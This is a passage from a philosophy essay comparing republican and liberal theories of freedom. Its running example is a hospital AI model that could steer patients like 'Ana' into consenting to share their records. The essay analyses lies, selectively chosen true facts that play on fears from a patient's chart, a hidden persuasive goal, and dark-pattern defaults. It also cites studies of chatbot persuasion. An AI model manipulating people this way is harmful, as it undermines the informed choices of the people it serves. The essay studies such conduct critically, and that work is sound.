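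Goldwater has the stronger argument about slavery. The laws that made people slaves were themselves severe and constant interference, so a theory of non-interference can count slaves as unfree without estimating how likely any master was to interfere. This conclusion is also stronger than Carter and Kramer's because it applies to every legally held slave, not just most of them.

But the argument doesn't apply to the giant or to Ana. A wall is disposed to stop whoever pushes against it, while a friendly doorkeeper is only able to stop people. Goldwater accepts this difference, since he contrasts a cell that a prisoner can escape from with guards who choose to release the prisoner. He also leaves open whether someone is unfree when another person, such as an employer, has power over them that no law supports. No law or rule stops Ana from refusing. Both theories can explain slavery, so it is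 a poor test between them.

### The probabilities in Ana's case

Let *q* be the chance that the assistant would try to steer a patient leaning toward refusal. Its attempts succeed three times in four, so refusal is closed to that patient with probability 0.75*q*. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 would refuse if asked in the standard wording, so on average the assistant would turn 150*q* refusals into consents.

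| Assistant | Chance that refusal is closed to a would-be refuser | Refusals lost per 1,000 patients | The same chance if the assistant were bent on getting consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 0% | 0 | 75% |
| *q* = 1% | 0.75% | 1.5 | 75% |
| *q* = 10% | 7.5% | 15 | 75% |
| *q* = 90% | 67.5% | 135 | 75% |
| Fixed form | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Liberals use the second column and see very different situations at 1% and 90%, while republicans use the last column and see the same power in both. Republicans can still say that patients are in far more danger at 90%, but they treat that danger as additional to the domination, whereas liberals count only the danger.

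Liberals can also object to a power that nobody has used. Suppose that *q* is 90% and that Ana leans toward yes from the beginning, so the assistant has no reason to steer her and never does. Its readiness to steer her still made it likely that a refusal would not have stood, and Kramer's definition of unfreedom covers what others are disposed to do. Liberals who count steering as a way of closing an option will therefore say that she was less free to refuse.

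It is less clear whether Carter and Kramer would count steering as interference. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes their view as holding that only physical prevention takes away liberty, and a steered patient can still tap "no". Kramer also holds that people remain free not to perform any particular action unless someone else, or a severe mental illness, has completely taken over their mind. By that standard, steering never removes the patient's freedom to refuse, and the 0.75*q figure fits a broader idea of interference, like Pettit's, that includes misrepresentation.

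Kramer could still count a different loss. His definition covers what people undergo as well as what they do, so one of the combinations open to Ana might be to hear only the standard wording and then refuse. Steering removes that combination even when she resists the steering and refuses. The chance of losing it is therefore *q*, which is 1% or 90% instead of 0.75% or 67.5%, but the contrast between the two situations hardly changes.

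A small *q* can also add up. Suppose the assistant makes fifty requests that Ana would rather refuse, and each time there is a separate 1% chance that it tries to steer her. The chance that at least one of her refusals fails is then 1 − 0.9925⁵⁰, or about 31%. But the 1% might instead be the chance that the assistant has a lasting tendency to steer. In that case there is a 99% chance that all her refusals stand, and a 1% chance that she loses about 37 of the fifty. Liberals who want to know how free Ana is need to know which kind of 1% applies, and they can't learn that by watching the assistant handle a single request.

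### What remains when the chance is almost zero

In version 2 the chance of interference is practically nil on each request, because the assistant has a settled disposition to use the standard wording. Does Ana still have anything to complain about?

Kramer would answer that there is not, at least as far as her freedom goes. She could have refused, and her refusal would have stood. She did not have to flatter the assistant or hide anything from it. The republican complaint relies on what would have happened if the assistant had been differently disposed, but almost anyone would be in danger if the people around them had different characters. Calling her unfree on that basis is "distortive", the word Kramer uses for the republican account of the giant.

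Republicans reply to Kramer that Ana lacks a refusal that would have stood whatever the assistant wanted, even though no action is closed to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination adds that people can dominate without wanting to. A man who rejects patriarchy, for example, may still have unjust power over women because of the position it gives him. Republicans can therefore call the giant's neighbours unfree without accusing the giant of anything.

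That makes their verdict on the giant easier to accept, but it leaves unclear whom the villagers could complain to. According to the same entry, people under domination typically have reason to resent either the dominator or the institutions that make the domination possible. The giant has behaved perfectly, and no institution made her strong. Ana can complain to the hospital, which chose the assistant and could have locked its wording. The republican view is more convincing about her than about the villagers because her complaint is about an arrangement that someone made and could change.

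A liberal will say that this is a complaint about risk, so it weakens as the risk falls. If the hospital had good evidence that *q* was one in a million, it would have exposed her to almost no risk. Republicans can only answer that she was entitled to settle the matter herself, and that even when the risk is tiny, someone else settles it. Neither side can derive its answer from premises the other accepts. They disagree about whether having the final say is part of freedom or only a good way to protect it.

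Boccacci agrees with the liberals that a power nobody will use doesn't reduce how much freedom people have, but argues that it makes that freedom less valuable. People can value a freedom apart from what they do with it. For example, someone who hates cigarettes may still be glad that whether to smoke is up to them. On this view, Ana was as free to refuse in version 2 as in version 3, but her freedom may have been worth less to her because it depended on the assistant's restraint. Boccacci therefore shares the republicans' objection to unused power but not their definition of freedom. Niko Kolodny also thinks something may be wrong in such cases, but he thinks the problem concerns inferiority rather than freedom.

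The disagreement matters in practice when removing a power also removes something useful. Unlike the assistant, a fixed form cannot answer a patient's questions. If *q* is 90%, switching to the form saves 135 refusals per 1,000 patients, and a liberal might well think that worth the loss. If *q* is 1%, it saves one or two, and every patient loses the chance to ask. In a formal comparison of the two theories, Christian List finds that freedom involves a trade-off between scope and robustness, which republicans find harder to resolve than liberals do. In version 2, a liberal would keep the assistant as it is. A republican has a reason to switch to the form even at *q* = 0, and must decide how many unanswered questions that reason justifies.

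## The objection that everyone would dominate everyone, and the view that the real wrong is inferiority

Replacing the assistant with a fixed form would remove one power over Ana, but she would still live among thousands of people who could do her far more harm if they joined forces. Two strong neighbours could break into her flat. If an unused power to interfere makes a person unfree, republicans have to explain why these neighbours don't make her unfree too. Burglary and assault threaten the basic liberties directly, so republicans cannot reply that nothing important is at stake.

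### The coalition problem

Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, examines the objection that some coalition of other people could always dominate any given person in any part of life, so it seems that nobody can ever have republican freedom. If Ana's town has 10,000 inhabitants, the other 9,999 could form almost 50 million coalitions of two.

Pettit replies that only actual coalitions, not potential ones, dominate people. Dowding objects that this makes domination depend on people's dispositions and what they expect of one another, so nobody could tell who dominates whom by looking at institutions alone. That is awkward for republicans, who say that a kindly master's disposition makes no difference to whether the slave is free.

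### Three masters and a slave

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) turns the difficulty into a full argument. He imagines three masters and one slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. Simpson describes two such cases, and Frank Lovett and Pettit later added the one in the top row for comparison.

| Case | Masters willing to interfere | Changes of mind needed before two of them can |
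|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | Two, who have already teamed up | None |
| Nearly coordinated | One | One |
| Non-coordinating | None | Two |

When the masters are nearly coordinated, Simpson thinks that each of the two kind ones plainly dominates the slave, who would suffer interference if either of them changed her mind. The hostile master does not dominate the slave, since she cannot interfere without a partner. Simpson gives two arguments for the harder claim that the slave is still unfree when all three masters are kind.

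One is about flattery. The slave has reason to flatter the masters in both cases, and Pettit himself treats the need to flatter as a mark of unfreedom.

The other is about a young Dalit, a member of the Indian castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join in attacking him, so he is at the mercy of the bystanders. If all the villagers came to reject the caste system, he could draw his water without a thought of danger, though only their convictions would have changed. Republicans hold that the goodwill of the powerful never makes anyone free, so Simpson concludes that they cannot count this change as a liberation.

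Republicans might reply that domination requires a single will. No one master could interfere with the slave of three kind masters just by deciding to, so perhaps nobody dominates that slave. Simpson answers that republicans themselves rely on powers that people hold only together. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A power over someone makes them unfree unless something other than its holders' goodwill keeps it in check.
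2. The state has great power over every citizen, so something outside the state must check it.
3. The people do this by being ready to vote, protest and, in the last resort, revolt.
4. No citizen can do it alone. The people have this power only together, and they have it even when nobody is organizing a revolt.
5. So people who could act together already have the power to do what they could do together.
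6. The three kind masters therefore have power over the slave, and the people around any individual have power over that individual.
7. Only their goodwill holds them back, since anyone who might protect the individual could also join the attackers.
8. Nobody who lives among other people is free.

Republicans can avoid the conclusion by denying step 5. But Simpson says they then can't claim that the people have power over the state, and so the state dominates everyone. He supports the step with the example of holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and could form a human chain to reach him. If someone shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, although no chain exists yet and none of them could save him alone.

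Simpson rejects step 1, arguing that people who reliably restrain themselves do not threaten anyone's freedom. A free society depends on having enough such people, as the older republicans believed when they praised civic virtue. If the same applies to an assistant with a settled disposition to use the standard wording, Ana was free in version 2.

### When a group has the power to act

Lovett and Pettit (2019) keep step 1 and reject step 5 in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. They say a corporation has a lasting will of its own because it has procedures for forming judgments and pursuing purposes across many situations. Shoppers who move prices by each buying what they like have no common will. Teams, such as the participants in a consumer boycott, fall in between because they act together but only for a limited purpose. Lovett and Pettit class the state with the corporation and the people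 with the teams.

They then ask when a set of individuals has the power to act as a team. Suppose that a woman jogs through the same park every evening, and that any two of the people living nearby could overpower her. Two of them would each like to attack her and would welcome a partner, but they cannot act together because neither knows about the other. They would need to know of each other's wish, to know that they both know it, and to have an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Neither can safely sound out the other, since in a healthy society the most likely result is exposure.

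Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if it already meets these conditions of awareness and strategy and lacks only the shared wish. In their example, a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the white customers know that if any of them orders him out, the others will help enforce the order, so they dominate him even if nobody says anything.

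This also explains how the people could restrain a government without dominating one another. In a country with active civic groups and memories of successful protest, citizens who resist an abuse of power can count on support. Someone who tried to recruit the public against a randomly chosen neighbour could not count on support and might well meet opposition. In a September 2026 paper, Pettit adds that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as for elections and court challenges, none of which is for persecuting an individual. He borrows a comparison from Lovett, in which drivers who all follow the rules of the road control whether they collide but gain no joint power to attack cyclists.

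### Possible for someone, or merely possible

The 2026 paper also states the principle behind these replies. Pettit holds that a person is dominated when an agent who can interfere with them already exists, but not when such an agent might only arise or an existing agent might gain the means. In both situations people should worry about interference to the extent that it is likely, but someone already in another's power has a further complaint, which stays the same however unlikely the power is to be used.

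In version 2, the assistant is already able to steer Ana, because it is running, has her chart, and needs no one else's cooperation. At a clinic with only paper forms, it is merely possible that a party with this power will turn up one day. The coalition problem therefore has much less force against the republican verdict on version 2 than against the claim that Ana's neighbours dominate her. Whether software can be a dominating agent is a separate question, but even if it cannot, the hospital is an existing corporate agent with a lasting will.

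The condition that a dominating agent must know its own means excludes the would-be attackers in the park, who have the strength but don't know that they have a partner. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate*, gives the example of a man who doesn't know that he has a gun in his bag. On Pettit's account, he dominates nobody. Nor does an armed man who hasn't noticed his potential victim, even if that is only because she took the precaution of keeping out of sight.

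In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly the kind of external constraint republicans ask for, and that people are likely to discover their power eventually. Pettit replies that he regards ignorance as the lack of a power, not a constraint on one. If people will probably find out what they could do, domination is probable but has not yet begun.

Suppose that, in the records case, nobody at the hospital has tested tailored wording, so nobody knows that it would win more consents. On Pettit's condition, the staff do not yet have that power over Ana, but they would acquire it once a pilot study revealed the effect. Oddly, the hospital could then avoid dominating its patients by deliberately not finding out what its software can do. Pettit can say that patients should worry about the discovery in proportion to its likelihood, but that is how liberals already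 treat any possible interference.

### How much of the objection survives

The reply succeeds against the most extreme form of the objection. It is not true that 50 million pairs of townspeople dominate Ana, because nearly all of them are strangers who have no plan and don't know each other's wishes. Simpson's holidaymakers are not a counterexample, because they can see the swimmer and each other, and everyone understands what a shout for help means. They are a capable team, which is why it seems right to say that they can save him.

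The reply is weaker where the members of a group know each other well. Lovett and Pettit admit that three kind masters could easily start to coordinate, and that the slave might have good reason to fear them. They still deny that the masters dominate the slave until the conditions of awareness and strategy hold. In their view, the slave's fear comes from the probability that the masters will acquire a power, not from a power they already have. But if probability can explain why this slave has to be careful, a liberal will ask why it cannot explain the same thing about other slaves.

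Simpson's reformed village is a further difficulty. A villager who wanted to attack the Dalit would find no partner and would risk disgrace, so Lovett and Pettit can say that something outside his own will restrains him. For the Dalit, though, this restraint consists of the other villagers' convictions, and nothing else checks the village as a whole. Dowding was right that dispositions would come back into the theory. Republicans can reasonably accept this, because it is safer to depend on hundreds of people, each of whom would have to fear the rest, than on a single master. But freedom as they understand it then rests partly on other people's decency, which is close to Simpson's conclusion.

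Pettit faces a similar problem with Kolodny's suggestion that the people could harm individuals simply by ceasing to restrain the state. He replies that a plan for checking the government does not include a plan for giving up the check. But people can stop checking the government without planning to. If enough citizens stop caring what happens to an unpopular minority, the state will be free to do as it likes to that minority. Pettit could say that the state, rather than the indifferent public, would then be dominating the minority. Even so, the minority's freedom would have depended on the public's continuing to care.

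The replies also imply, perhaps to republicans' surprise, that requiring several officials to agree may not remove their power over someone's choice. Suppose that the hospital in version 3 can replace the fixed form only if two of its three data officers approve, and that all three think tailored wording is wrong. Unlike the people around the park, the officers meet every week, have a procedure for changing forms, and would know at once if a colleague changed her mind. They therefore satisfy Lovett and Pettit's conditions for a capable team. Requiring two approvals makes steering less likely, but if nothing outside the office restrains the officers, they still have power over Ana's choice, as kind masters would.

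### The general with the missiles

Some remote threats involve no coalition. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. The general had no wish to fire them, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus thought it absurd to say that his own freedom increased when the general gave the missiles up. Pettit's distinction doesn't help republicans here, because the general exists, has the missiles and knows that he has them.

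Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts that the general makes people unfree. Some republicans, including Lovett, try to avoid this result by saying that domination can arise only between people who already take account of each other. Bryan rejects that condition because people can depend on someone they know nothing about. Other limits remain. The interference would have to be intentional, threaten people's standing as citizens, and be possible without a drastic change in human nature or society.

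Bryan thinks such threats are mainly useful for showing where a society's protections are weak. A private citizen can own nuclear missiles only if governments have failed to track old weapons and enforce the law, and both failures can be remedied. Bryan makes the same argument about Paul Sagar's example of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, whose power to raise prices seems to make almost everyone in the world unfree. Bryan agrees that OPEC threatens people's freedom, and thinks the remedy is to regulate global markets. Bryan admits that the more protections a society makes unchangeable, the less its citizens can decide for themselves.

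This position is consistent, but a liberal could reach the same diagnosis without calling anyone unfree, by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous harm. Bryan's approach is more useful for a case like Ana's, where the likely harm is too small to matter much in a calculation of risk, because it directs attention to the hospital's reliance on the assistant's disposition. On Bryan's limits, whether this reliance makes Ana unfree depends on whether control over her records affects her standing as a citizen. Control over one form may not affect it, although Bryan warns that power over small choices often comes with power over larger ones.

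### Whether a mugger dominates

Dorothea Gädeke offers a different answer to the objection that everyone would dominate everyone. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination seems to be the same thing as interference. Pettit holds that the mugger dominates his victim, but only in that situation, whereas Gädeke argues that he may not dominate anyone.

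Her answer depends on the society around the park. In an ordinary society, the mugger loses his power when someone arrives who can stop him, and the courts will punish him if the police catch him. He restricts his victim's choices and may kill her, but the law's response confirms that she has the same standing as anyone else. In a sexist society that tolerates attacks on women, he can do what he likes to a woman even in front of witnesses. This power is robust because other people's attitudes and habits support it, and Gädeke reserves the word "domination" for power of this kind. He does not dominate the male visitors, since he would face punishment for attacking them.

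A woman who hides behind a tree escapes this mugger, but the norms that leave her defenceless remain. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, which requires no particular dominator. Pettit would say that until some man actually has power over her, she is only at risk of domination.

Gädeke's view explains why Ana's neighbours do not dominate her. They could overpower her, but the law is on her side. However, the view also implies that a person held at gunpoint by a mugger may not be dominated. Many readers will find this hard to accept, even though Gädeke agrees that the mugger violates the victim's freedom of choice.

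In version 2, the assistant's power comes from the hospital's lasting arrangements for dealing with patients, so it is not a lucky opportunity like the mugger's. Gädeke would also ask whether these arrangements give patients a lower standing than the people who run the hospital. The arrangements probably do if a patient who complained of being steered would get nowhere because everyone assumes that hospitals may present requests as they please. If a regulator would take the complaint seriously and punish the hospital, the power looks more like an ordinary criminal's. The dominating party would have to be the hospital or its staff, because Gädeke treats domination as a social practice between humans and expressly leaves aside powerful non-human beings such as gods and aliens.

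### Being ranked below another person

Kolodny thinks that republicans are mistaken about what is wrong with slavery and similar relationships. In *The Pecking Order*, he argues that people have a claim against standing in a relation of inferiority to another person. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains that such relations hold only between natural persons who interact or belong to the same society. They can consist in one person having power or authority over the other, having more power than the other over third parties, or receiving more regard for no good reason.

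His account therefore covers some wrongs that involve no power to interfere. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a place where many drivers pick up white hitchhikers but none pick up Black ones. A driver who passes someone by does not interfere with that person's choices, but the practice still puts white people above Black people.

But not every inequality of power is objectionable. Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make an inequality less bad or not bad at all. The inequality may be brief, easy to escape, or limited in what the more powerful person can demand. For example, a flight attendant can give passengers orders only on the plane, and a teacher has authority over students only in certain matters. Bondage and caste are the extreme cases without tempering.

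Kolodny calls the republican idea of domination an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, about invasion and about hierarchy. He also thinks domination is inescapable on this idea, because any will, including a group's, can dominate, and the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. According to Icardi, under Kolodny's own theory there is no relation of inferiority between Kramer's gentle giant and the villagers.

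Icardi argues that these criticisms do not apply to Gädeke, because on her view domination requires a lasting inequality between the parties, not just the possibility of interference. Kolodny agrees that his criticisms may not apply to her, but says this is because she is really describing inferiority. She condemns exposure to someone's power only when it reflects unequal status, and she thinks systemic domination can exist without anyone who dominates. Kolodny seems right that she has moved away from the idea of being subject to another's will. Readers who find her treatment of the mugger more convincing than Pettit's have some reason to think that they were concerned about status all along.

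### Pettit's answer to Kolodny

Pettit denies that his theory concerns mere possibilities. He argues that one agent's power over another is a fact about the actual world, even though we describe that power by saying what the agent could do. He also argues that "master" and "servitude" refer primarily to power, and that low rank usually follows from being under someone's power. Slavery is wrong for so many reasons that it can serve as an example for both his theory and the inferiority view, which he thinks describe two different evils.

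Pettit's strongest objection concerns the remedy. As he reads Kolodny, greater power creates inferiority only if the stronger party uses it or welcomes having it, or the weaker party submits, for example by feeling afraid or grateful. On that view, Nora's problem in *A Doll's House* would disappear if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted the power that the law gave him. Nora could also end it herself by becoming defiant, and Pettit points out that she might then be to blame if she didn't. A republican would say instead that she needs a change in the law.

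Kolodny could answer Pettit's objection with an example from his 2025 replies, in which a state announces harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Nobody gains power from this, but the state shows some citizens less regard. A marriage law that puts wives under their husbands' authority could demean Nora in the same way, however Torvald feels about it. Pettit's objection therefore works against the part of Kolodny's theory about one person's power over another, but not clearly against the whole theory.

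### The people behind the assistant

Under Kolodny's theory, Ana has no complaint against the assistant itself, because it is not a natural person and so cannot be her superior. He would also think it a mistake to rank her below the hospital as an organization. But he says of the state that under the robes and badges there are only other people, and the same is true of a hospital. Ana could therefore have a complaint against the managers who decide what the assistant may do.

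In version 2, Ana's complaint would be weak. The managers have not used the assistant to steer her. They may be pleased to have the option, but Ana doesn't know about it, so she is neither fearful nor grateful. Their power is also limited to one request, which she can refuse, although changing hospitals to avoid them might be difficult. Her complaint would be much stronger if the hospital gave its donors and senior staff the fixed form and left everyone else to the assistant. That would show ordinary patients less regard even if the assistant never steered anyone.

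Kolodny also describes conditions under which officials can exercise power without becoming anyone's superior. Among other things, they must act for impersonal reasons, be subject to their own decisions and answer to the people they govern. Hospital managers could meet similar conditions by justifying the assistant's wording publicly, using the same assistant when they are patients, and answering to patients for what it does. Pettit remarks that it is unclear whether officials must be forced to meet such conditions or may choose to. If choosing is enough, the managers can remove Ana's complaint by behaving well, just as the assistant did.

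Suppose Ana learns a year later what the assistant could have done. Her most natural complaint would be that the managers had left it to the assistant to decide whether her refusal would stand. She might also feel that they had looked down on her, but she has no evidence that they did. The first is a complaint about power, which Pettit's theory explains better than Kolodny's does. Kolodny's theory better explains why that complaint seems so much less serious than a slave's, since nobody used the form to treat Ana as an inferior.

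## When steering a choice counts as interfering with it

Ana complains that the managers left it to the assistant whether her refusal would stand. Their obvious reply is that the assistant could not have tapped "yes" for her, but could only have talked to her and arranged the screen. Republicans hold that an unused power dominates only if using it would be interference, and they do not count every influence as interference. For example, a friend who changes Ana's mind in conversation does not dominate her. Whether Ana was dominated in version 2 therefore depends on what the assistant could have done to get a yes, and on how well it would have worked.

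Suppose it could have used any of four methods. The table sets each against the three forms of interference that Pettit recognizes.

| What the assistant could do | Does it remove the option to refuse? | Does it replace it? | Does it misrepresent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say falsely that refusing will delay her treatment | No | No | Yes |
| Choose and order true facts to play on anxieties it knows from her chart | No | No | Usually, if she takes the assistant to be neutral |
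| Preset the answer to "yes", or make "no" slow to reach | No | Yes, if she minds the extra effort | Only if the design hides "no" or gives a false impression of it |
| Give her a good argument that she can assess | No | No | No |

### Lies and good arguments

The lie about treatment is deception. Ana can refuse without penalty, but she now believes there is one, so the lie interferes with her choice even if she was about to say yes. A lie about what happens if she agrees would also interfere, such as a false claim that the company will delete her records after a month. If she doesn't believe the lie, she still sees her options as they are, and the attempt to interfere has failed.

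Now suppose the assistant tells Ana that systems trained mostly on younger patients' records make more mistakes with people her age, and shows her good evidence. She can still refuse without penalty, and she better understands what refusing means. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes an early definition by Pettit on which interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. A good argument improves Ana's situation of choice, even if she would rather not have heard the argument.

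It matters that Ana can assess the argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The people talking to it could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of false claims they heard had almost no bearing on whether they felt their partner had made things up. If the assistant gave Ana 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour, she could not assess them, even if they were all true. Its influence would then depend on which claims it had picked, and why.

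### True facts chosen to play on a fear

True statements selected to steer a choice are the hardest case, and they matter most here because the assistant's tailored wording consists of them. They can interfere with the choice only by misrepresenting an option. Pettit counts manipulation as one way of misrepresenting an option, which leaves the question of what manipulation is.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws on the philosophical literature to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Someone who persuades rationally is open about their goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person to think them over. A manipulator deliberately bypasses the other person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose work on online manipulation the paper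 cites, treat hidden influence as the distinguishing feature of manipulation. By either standard, the tailored wording looks manipulative. The assistant doesn't tell Ana that it is trying to get a yes, and it picks facts for their effect on her fears rather than their importance to her decision.

But a person can be manipulated and still have an accurate picture of her options. In the records case, the patient who worries about strangers hears a great deal about encryption and only a passing remark that the company's staff can open the files. She comes away believing that no stranger will read hers, so the assistant has misled her using only true statements. By contrast, the patient who has just recovered from a serious illness hears about the people the research might help. She feels grateful and agrees, knowing exactly what she is agreeing to and what refusing would have involved. It is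 hard to say what the assistant has misrepresented to her, unless her gratitude kept her from taking in the risks.

One reason to think the first patient's case is more typical is that people treat emphasis as information. If a pharmacist spends five minutes on one side effect, the customer concludes that it's the one to worry about. Patients think the hospital's assistant is explaining the request, so they will assume it spends the most time on what matters most. If it has instead divided its time to get a yes, it has misled them about what matters. Someone buying a car expects the dealer to dwell on the car's good points and makes allowances. The same true sentences can therefore misrepresent an option when they come from a guide presumed to be neutral, but not when they come from an open advocate.

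An experiment supports the idea that people take the same words differently once they know the speaker's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a label saying it was an AI, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone, and only 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label alone made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

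About half of this chatbot's influence, then, depended on people not knowing what it was trying to do. This suggests that hiding its purpose added to its influence, as one would expect if listeners rely on a speaker's neutrality. It doesn't show that half of the influence was manipulation. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and the half that remained once people knew may have depended partly on false claims that nobody caught.

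Every explanation selects what to include, even the hospital's standard wording, and a clumsy explanation can mislead as badly as a cunning one. Whether the selection counts as interference depends on the reason for it. On the definition that Hamilton quotes, people do not interfere by accident. His example is a passenger who happens to take the Metro seat that someone else likes. If the standard wording misleads patients and nobody has noticed, the hospital should correct it, but it has not yet interfered with anyone. It begins to interfere if the managers learn of the mistake and keep the wording because it brings in more consents.

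### Defaults and slow buttons

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely to be chosen without ruling out the others. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation and coercion, and Hamilton points to work by Marianna Capasso that applies republican ideas to nudges in digital design. Although a nudge doesn't remove an option, it can still replace or misrepresent one.

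On Pettit's account, adding a penalty to an option replaces that option only if the person minds the penalty. If Ana must go through three extra screens to refuse, and she minds them at all, the assistant has replaced "refuse" with "refuse after three more screens", which is strictly interference. For most patients the screens would be a trivial penalty, and Pettit thinks people may need no protection against those. But the screens might determine the choice of a patient who is in pain or can barely read them.

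If Ana can see a preset "yes" and change it with one tap, refusing takes almost no effort. The preset could still mislead her if she takes it for her doctor's recommendation when her doctor has made none. A pale grey "no" at the bottom of a long page is worse, because she may not realize that she can refuse. In the image of the open doors, the three screens make the door to refusal hard to open, while the grey button hides it.

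These differences probably explain why some studies of design find large effects and others hardly any. The trial of blood pressure monitoring found no clear difference between opt-in and opt-out wording. In earlier experiments, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested designs that companies use to push people into agreeing, and recorded how many people signed up for a service of doubtful value. Mild versions more than doubled the share who accepted, and aggressive versions nearly quadrupled it. A hospital could therefore get more consents by making "no" hard to find or tiresome to choose, even without a clever assistant.

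### Offers and penalties

The hospital might also pay for consent. Pettit treats rewards and penalties differently. If the hospital offers Ana a £20 voucher for agreeing, she can still refuse on the same terms as before, or agree and turn the voucher down, so the offer adds an option and removes none. If the hospital charges her £20 for refusing, it replaces the free refusal with one that costs money. An assistant that could only make honest offers of reward would not dominate her.

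Either way, though, Ana ends up £20 worse off if she refuses than if she agrees, so the £20 difference doesn't show whether she faces an offer or a penalty. That depends on whether refusing leaves her worse off than if the hospital had never wanted the records. A hospital that raises everyone's parking fee by £20 and refunds the patients who agree may call the refund a reward, but patients who refuse pay £20 that they would otherwise have kept.

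Pettit adds, in a footnote, that an offer a person cannot reject reduces freedom just as a penalty does, however welcome it is. Suppose the hospital puts the name of every consenting patient on a wall of thanks. Most might enjoy the recognition, but a patient who wants to help anonymously no longer has that option. The hospital has interfered with the option of saying yes, although it was trying to make that option more attractive.

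### The persuader and the gullible

Marilyn Friedman has objected that Pettit's definition counts harmless people as dominators. A very persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, this person dominates every gullible person they meet, even if they would never take anyone's money. Like the coalition problem, this looks like an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "cheap domination", which is too common to be worth complaining about.

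Republicans can argue that if the persuader could get the money only by giving listeners good reasons that they could assess, the persuader would have no power to interfere with them, and so would not dominate them. But gullible people, more or less by definition, believe things without good reason, and the persuader would have to mislead them to exploit this. Republicans can then say that the persuader's power comes from the ability to deceive these people, not from eloquence. On this view, fewer people count as dominators, but some still do, since most eloquent people can lie.

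The law reduces it further. A persuader who lied to get people's savings would be committing fraud, and the victims could go to court, so they don't depend only on the persuader's good nature. But the people who most need this protection may not get it, because victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to complain or may never find out, and it is harder to prove a case against someone who said only true things.

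For the cases that remain, republicans can accept Friedman's conclusion, which may be less strange than it sounds. When a rich, confused old man makes a charming new friend, his relatives worry before the friend has asked for anything, and they may well say that he is at the friend's mercy. A liberal will reply that they worry because such friends quite often ask for money, which is a point about probability. The example shows that Friedman's persuader is not obviously absurd, though it doesn't settle the old dispute.

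All this relies on a distinction between misleading people and merely influencing them. Pettit doesn't want the definition of interference to depend on moral judgments, because he thinks that even a morally justified hindrance takes away freedom. Whether a speaker has misled someone is largely a question of fact, since we can compare the listener's beliefs with the truth. It is much harder to judge whether the speaker has exploited someone without deciding what speakers owe their listeners. Republicans therefore do better to ask whether the steering misled Ana than whether it exploited her.

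Hamilton takes a broader view, arguing that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media dominate their users because they shape what people think and do, and users cannot hold anyone to account for it. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. The man does change his behaviour to avoid the algorithm, as a courtier might to avoid a prince. But if any unaccountable influence on people's thoughts were enough for domination, a popular novelist would dominate readers, and so would Friedman's persuader, even when being honest.

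Friedman's persuader is one of many people whom the gullible might happen to meet, whereas the assistant's power over Ana comes from its role. The hospital has given it the job of asking, and patients have to give it some answer. It has access to their fears through their charts, and they assume that it is neutral. Under these conditions, a skilled persuader could easily misrepresent an option, though we don't yet know how skilled such systems are.

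### How well chatbots persuade

Most of the evidence is about politics. Before the American presidential election of 2024, researchers had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The study's supplement, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), also reports how people said they would vote. Stated voting intentions differed between people who had talked to rival chatbots by two to three percentage points in the United States and six to ten in Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade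 them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Other experiments have found larger effects on opinions about policies, which are probably easier to change than a choice of president. Vargiu and Nai describe a British study of more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using every technique they tested could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who were initially opposed. This combination of techniques also made the chatbot less accurate.

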